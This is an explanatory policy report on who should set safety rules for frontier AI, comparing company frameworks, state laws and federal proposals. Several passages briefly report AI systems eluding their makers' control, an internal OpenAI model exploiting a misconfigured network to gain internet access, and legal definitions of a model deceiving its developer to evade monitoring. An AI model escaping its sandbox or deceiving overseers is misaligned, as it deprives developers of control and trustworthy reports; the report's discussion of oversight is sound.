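# Who Should Set Safety Rules for Frontier AI, and How to Keep the Rules from Costing More Than the Risks

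## What a frontier AI safety rule contains and the two ways it can be wrong

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a laboratory procedure, whereas older AI systems did a single job. A model at the frontier this year will fall behind it as newer ones appear. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers. In the United States, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also includes Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

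Since 2025, a state legislature, the White House, members of Congress and developers have written or proposed safety rules for frontier AI models. They disagree at least as much about who should write the rules as about how strict the rules should be.

### The dangers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) surveys the evidence on AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to it, under a mandate from the governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in the UK. It groups the risks under three headings, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Frontier safety rules mostly leave jobs aside. They cover the most serious cases of misuse and malfunction, above all cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control.

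A model helps a hacker by finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them. Underground marketplaces already sell crude versions of this help, including ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The best models are more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities led to a presidential order on AI security within two months.

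The fear with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give an untrained person expert advice. That person would still have to obtain materials and make a working weapon, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that these practical barriers leave the real-world risk very uncertain.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. The ASIS summary still called this danger hypothesised. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, by September 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. These reports make the danger harder to treat as pure speculation, although a system that escapes its limits for a while is not yet one that nobody can stop.

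Lawmakers use the term "catastrophic risk" for the risk that a model contributes to mass death or very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the bill's text, which excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A model that repeats information from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, even if the reader intends harm.

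### The four parts of a rule

Every safety rule has to settle who is covered, what they must do, who checks, and what happens on a breach.

A rule's coverage comes first because it determines which developers must pay to comply. SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, since better training methods can make a small model as capable as last year's large one. But a company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider may be able to check it. Because the threshold will go out of date, the law requires a state department to review it every year from 2027.

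The duties vary far more. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. Each developer, not the legislature, sets the thresholds for how much danger is too much, and is legally bound by them. Pre-release review is a heavier duty, in which government staff test a model before the public can use it. Licensing is heavier still, because a developer needs official permission to build or release a model.

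Someone then has to check whether the developer has complied. That could be the developer itself, a government office or a private auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, provides for private auditors. Under the version described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would each retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess their safety measures. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time.

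If a company violates SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine probably matters less than the publicity. Because a fine comes only after a violation, some proposals add emergency orders, which would let the government temporarily stop or restrict a model that officials judge an imminent danger.

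A rule's strictness depends on all of its parts together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that included independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The pact settled who was covered and what they should do. Six weeks later, ABC News noted, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The auditors would check compliance, but because the pact was voluntary, breaking it still carried no legal penalty.

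When a state and the federal government both write rules, someone must also decide which rule takes precedence. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a federal "ceiling" prevents them from being stricter.

### Too weak or too strict

A rule is miscalibrated when its strictness does not fit the risk. If it is too weak, it allows harm that a better rule would have stopped. If it is too strict, its burden outweighs the harm it prevents, because developers delay useful products, complete paperwork that doesn't improve safety, or decide not to build something.

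Both worries appear in official texts. California's legislature wrote about catastrophic risk and about not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The White House's June 2026 presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The FRONTIER Act summary combines both concerns in one benchmark, which treats safety measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

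A rule can also be too strict for one company and too weak for another. A threshold based on computing power may cover a large, harmless model and miss a smaller one that is good at designing pathogens. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

Drug approval shows why people notice one kind of mistake more than the other. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children. The victims could be identified, and newspapers could print their photographs. Suppose a regulator holds back a good heart drug for three years. Some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but their death certificates list heart disease, and no one can tell which patients they were. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards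 delay.

AI rules have the same lopsided record-keeping. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state will publish anonymised summaries of these incidents each year, but the law creates no similar record of products that developers shelve because of it. The downside of strict rules becomes obvious mainly when officials take away something people already use, as happened in June 2026 when the government forced two Anthropic models off the market.

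The comparison with drugs fails in two ways, though. Drugs harm patients often enough for a regulator to learn from the data, while the catastrophes that frontier rules target are rare or have never happened. If a rule left a 2% chance of disaster each year, to use an invented figure, ten years would pass without a disaster about 82% of the time (0.98^10). A weak rule can therefore look sound for a decade, and its failure becomes visible only after a disaster.

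The other difference is political. Frontier developers know exactly what a rule costs them and can lobby against it, whereas patients who miss out on an unapproved drug do not know they have missed out and cannot lobby. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, reports that the Trump administration shelved an earlier draft of the June order after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. AI regulators may therefore not be as cautious as drug regulators, and may well face pressure to be lenient, at least until something goes badly wrong.

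Evidence about AI risks arrives more slowly than new models do. As a result, Bengio and colleagues write, officials may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm data.

### Five tests for a rule-setter

Nobody can be sure of getting a rule's strictness right the first time, so it matters a great deal who sets the rule and who can correct it. Five criteria help compare the candidates: technical knowledge, incentives, speed, accountability and reach.

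A rule-setter needs to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The US government can make that distinction for cars. Its researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside, publish the data and write national standards. The nearest American equivalent for AI is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed. Several developers have agreed to give it access to models before release, but access is of limited use without enough people to test the models. ABC News reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

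Knowledge does not help much if the rule-setter has reasons to ignore it. A rule-setter's incentives depend on what it stands to lose from each kind of mistake. A developer loses sales when a rule is too strict, but much of the harm from a weak rule would fall on other people. An auditor may fear losing a client. Officials answer to their superiors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that CAISI will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, which would improve its knowledge even if it worsened its incentives.

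The candidates differ sharply in how quickly they act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even after a law passes, its measures can take time to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three federal bills but notes that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Department, by contrast, acted against Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the June order. It used export controls, which are legal limits on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

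Quick action by a few officials raises a problem of accountability, because the public may not be able to see the rule or challenge it. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, adds that the test for which models count would be classified. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published hacking test could help hackers. But the administration kept the whole framework secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse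 the other. It presents this as a hypothetical and gives no evidence that it has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under a secret rule. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer redact sensitive passages but requires it to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

Reach is the power to bind the parties that matter. California can fine a company that does business there, but it has little hold over a lab in Beijing. Companies can make promises only for themselves. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and nobody can recall the copies. IISD notes that their misuse is also harder to prevent and trace. A rule that binds only the most careful developers may achieve little if a careless one can release an equally dangerous model.

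### Main events, September 2025 to December 2026

- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, which National Law Review calls the first state law of its kind; most of it takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and its hacking abilities.
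- 5 May 2026: The administration announces voluntary agreements that give CAISI early access to several developers' models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which disclaims any mandatory licensing.
- 4 June 2026: A bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
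- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public loses access to them.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework and declines to publish it.
- 14 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.
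- 29 September 2026: Trump and AI executives agree on the voluntary safety pact, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
- Early October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
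- Early December 2026: The force sets a 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors.
- By 4 December 2026: Congress has three frontier AI proposals before it, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would preempt stronger state laws.

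## The case for letting AI companies set their own limits

Supporters of self-regulation argue first that a developer knows its own model better than outsiders do. Its staff trained the model, can run it with the public safeguards switched off, and see many of its failures before anyone outside does. CAISI, with its small budget, cannot match that knowledge. A company can also change its policy in days, without a vote. When readers pointed out in early 2026 that one of Anthropic's danger thresholds was ambiguous, the company published a clearer definition within six weeks, and its version history shows two more revisions by the end of May. Congress is much slower, as the summer's stalled AI bills showed.

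A public failure also hurts the developer. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told AI companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if an AI product helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He thinks a lab that finds its unreleased models frightening should slow down on its own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

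Lawmakers have also used company policies as a model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic argue only that limits a company sets for itself are worth having until there is a law. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are good enough.

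### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, shows how a safety framework works. It starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. A model reaches the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.

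Staff then test the model against that description. They have to draw out its full ability, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises AI filters against dangerous use, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards), and security controls. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It recommends much tougher security for the whole industry but does not promise to reach that level alone.

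Finally, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable and the company should go ahead. Staff write a Risk Report on the company's models for them every three to six months. The board and a separate trust usually hear of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose.

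Other thresholds are harder to apply, such as the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

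On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the difference matters because the policy makes outside review automatic only for heavily redacted reports on models that cross the threshold. Anthropic's own officers decide whether a model has crossed it.

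Google and OpenAI follow much the same sequence but use different labels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", and in April Google added "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the addition but finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and in May it published a companion document on how its practices fit California and EU law.

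### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI acted on its framework in August 2026, after judging that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework committed the company to pause development and work out further safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The announcement followed a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the hack. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

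This is the best evidence that a voluntary limit can bind. OpenAI set a limit in advance, judged that it had reached it, and stopped part of its work without an official ordering it to. Still, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, since most of it dated from 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic did not pause at all, citing a 186-page risk report and arguing that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Two companies that claim to be careful had made opposite decisions within days, and no outsider had the authority to say which was right.

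In September an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network and gained limited access to the internet, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Afterwards it cut live internet access from frontier training, added layers of isolation and used its strongest models to test the defences. It also says it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

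OpenAI made these changes within weeks, faster than any legislature could have required them. But Lorica describes much of this kind of security as "basic hygiene", and OpenAI had lacked it despite knowing its own systems best.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

A lab that pauses alone loses ground to the others. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs avoid this problem by agreeing on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

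OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Let p be the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average of −ln p over a long text is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/8 every time would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be written as a minimum perplexity.

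OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge body of text. Perplexity measures that process directly. Developers would commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

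The proposal includes a measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded the limit.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubts that a limit can be based on loss alone. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code by rewarding good results. A limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. It would also push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment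 problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also worries labs would use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

The available figures support Kaplan's main point. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when perplexity stays the same, the capability of open-weight reasoning models rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though that would still be a large effect.

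Labs might also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit, even though it may be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also expect an "overhang", a stock of unused training improvements that a lab could apply all at once when the limit ends or that a rival could steal. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but OpenAI has not named one.

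### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights without disclosing it, which can be sensible for security. The scores are therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of how companies behave.

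*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the written policies of 12 companies. All 12 explain how the company may update its policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

A company that sets its own limits can also change them, as Anthropic has done. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It judged the risk minimal, and its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. A regulated company that missed a deadline could not normally move it. However, Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, and it has also met a goal early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks.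 The company wanted the system to be at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and in October 2026, almost three months ahead of the deadline, it declared the goal met by its own assessment.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The rewritten policy drops that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company can still choose to pause. It also still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic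 no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for self-regulation. If a company promises to stop only when it is ahead, the promise offers the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### The call to slow down together

The heads of the labs have said much the same. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down jointly. He wrote that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators internal access and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would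 match this. Garekar also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. In July, 1,134 lab employees had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the chief executives' call for one.

The case for self-regulation depends on the claim that developers know their models best, yet the people who run these companies say that acting alone is not enough. A sceptic can discount some of what they say, because they risk little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody has organised.

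Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under competition law, so AI companies take a legal risk when they act together. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under Pachocki's plan each lab would adopt the limits individually, which may look less like a cartel, though a plaintiff could still point out that the labs' limits are the same.

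Some safety staff at AI companies have stopped trusting the process. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Two departures from companies of this size are too few to show how widespread this distrust is, and other safety staff have stayed. Robinson's departure still deserves attention because the public learns what a framework has achieved largely from reports like the ones he led.

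### Whether the leading labs want rules that hurt cheaper rivals

Sacks said that Amodei's appeal looked like "regulatory capture", in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer ones. The timing adds to that suspicion, as Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take some of their business.

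The labs answer that the rules they want would fall mainly on themselves. Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. OpenAI asks for regulation based on capability, and Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores shows competitors where it stands. A limit on capability would also bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to keep rivals down. Trump complained that the regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, which is incompatible with what Sacks says if both mean the same rule.

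The charge is stronger against other kinds of rule. Audits and secure facilities have large fixed costs, which are harder for a small company to bear. SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses that problem, but it helps open-weight developers less because some of them are large. Open-weight developers cannot monitor or recall every copy of a model, so a law that required either would effectively ban publishing weights. Closed labs would benefit from such a law, whatever their motives.

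Lorica is cautious about new regulation and considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, but he still does not think labs should write their own rules. He would have regulators take the labs' technical advice and make the decision themselves.

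## The case for state laws, and for overriding them

In the United States, state legislatures have made most of those decisions so far. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a reworked final version on 27 March 2026. In early July, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Opponents had begun trying to block such laws at the federal level before California passed the first one.

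### What the three laws require

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In all three states, the framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The ten topics are worded almost identically in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the RAISE text from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

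A company can still drop a promise from its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unconditional promise to pause. But it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

The three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and they define these incidents in the same four ways. Three of the definitions require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many near misses meet none of these definitions. For example, when an OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it unless the model had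 used deception.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and help pay for oversight. The Illinois penalties described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* match New York's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 (most of it) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
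| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, "in detail", reviewed yearly | Yes, reviewed yearly |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
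| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### The case for the states

One argument for state laws is that the states acted while Congress did not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom made this argument when he signed the law, calling it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Illinois moved especially fast. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill's sponsor filed her first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and that both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for it and the House 110 to 0, and it had sponsors from both parties.

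States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Illinois will learn whether yearly audits catch lapses that companies miss or hide, and New York whether a specialist office improves enforcement. There is no clean control group, however, because the same few companies operate in every state, and a developer that tightens its procedures for an Illinois auditor will probably tighten them in California too. Other states can still learn from the audits, since Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each report.

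Having several regulators also protects against the failure of any one. If CAISI softened its findings, as its critics fear, a state attorney general could still sue a company that ignored its own framework. This works only if state officials can recognise a violation, and few of them have tested a frontier model. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its office, which should help with the budget, but the office will have to compete with those developers for experts.

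### The case for one national rule

The most common objection to state AI laws is that companies would face a "patchwork" of them. In his December 2025 order on AI, Trump warned of 50 different regulatory regimes and said they would be hardest on start-ups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork with a single statute.

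The start-up argument is weak against these three laws. A company with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the framework, audit and registration duties. It must report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model only if it has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, which few start-ups can afford to do.

Another objection to state rules is that they affect people who cannot vote for the legislators who write them. Developers release the same models across the country, so a California rule also affects people in Ohio. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to set national policy promptly. The full title of the House hearing framed the choice as one between a nationwide strategy and "Californication". The objection would apply even to a good rule, but how much it matters depends on what the rule does. Ohioans lose little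 when California makes a company publish a safety document, but they would lose much more if California could keep a model off the market.

States also copy one another's mistakes. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes a 2025 California requirement that large platforms label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect and warned of threats to privacy, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. So a law isn't necessarily good just because several states have passed similar ones.

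State officials also generally lack access to classified information about threats. If intelligence agencies learned that a foreign group was trying to build a particular pathogen, federal testers could check whether a model would help with it, while a state office might never hear of the plot. This is a strong reason for the federal government to run tests and set danger thresholds, but a weaker one for overriding the present state laws, which leave thresholds and testing to the developers. Those laws also let developers redact published documents to protect national security and allow state officials to pass incident reports to federal agencies.

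### How far the three laws conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. DLA Piper (2026) says much the same about their transparency rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois has added to an emerging patchwork.

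The disagreement is partly about what counts as a conflict. In the strict sense, two laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. The main duties in the three state laws do not conflict in this sense. If a developer learns of a critical incident on a Monday morning, New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday morning, while California allows 15 days. A report sent to all three states by Thursday morning meets every deadline, and each law lets the developer amend it later. The framework requirements are even easier to reconcile. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York requires more detail, but a document detailed enough for New York should satisfy the other two states.

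Duplication is a more realistic complaint. A developer will have to report the same incident to three offices, keep two registrations current and pay two sets of charges. If it failed to report an incident to any of them, the three states could fine it up to $3 million in total for a first violation and up to $7 million for a repeat ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the others). These sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Dealing with three offices is manageable, but dealing with fifty might not be.

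The laws could also diverge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, finds that parts of RAISE differ markedly from California's law and notes that New York's new office can write regulations. The office may consider further reporting and publication duties, so companies cannot yet know everything New York will require.

So far, however, state laws have mostly become more alike. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

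New York dropped some protections from RAISE before the law was final. When Hochul first signed it, she announced a deal to rewrite it, with published frameworks and a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and has lower fines than the original proposal.

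The patchwork claim is more convincing for AI law as a whole. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted state bills related to AI, but these include budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which have nothing to do with testing frontier models. R Street itself describes several separate patchworks, including one on algorithmic pricing, and Congress could standardise pricing rules without affecting SB 53.

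Companies can comply with every state's frontier law by following the strictest one. This weakens the objection that the laws create a patchwork, but it strengthens the objection about who decides, because one state's legislature can in effect set the rule for everyone.

### Floors, ceilings and exchanges

Preemption can take several forms. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical incidents within seven days. If the federal rule were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter because developers would have to report within seven days anyway. If it were a ceiling, New York would lose its shorter deadline and every developer would have seven days.

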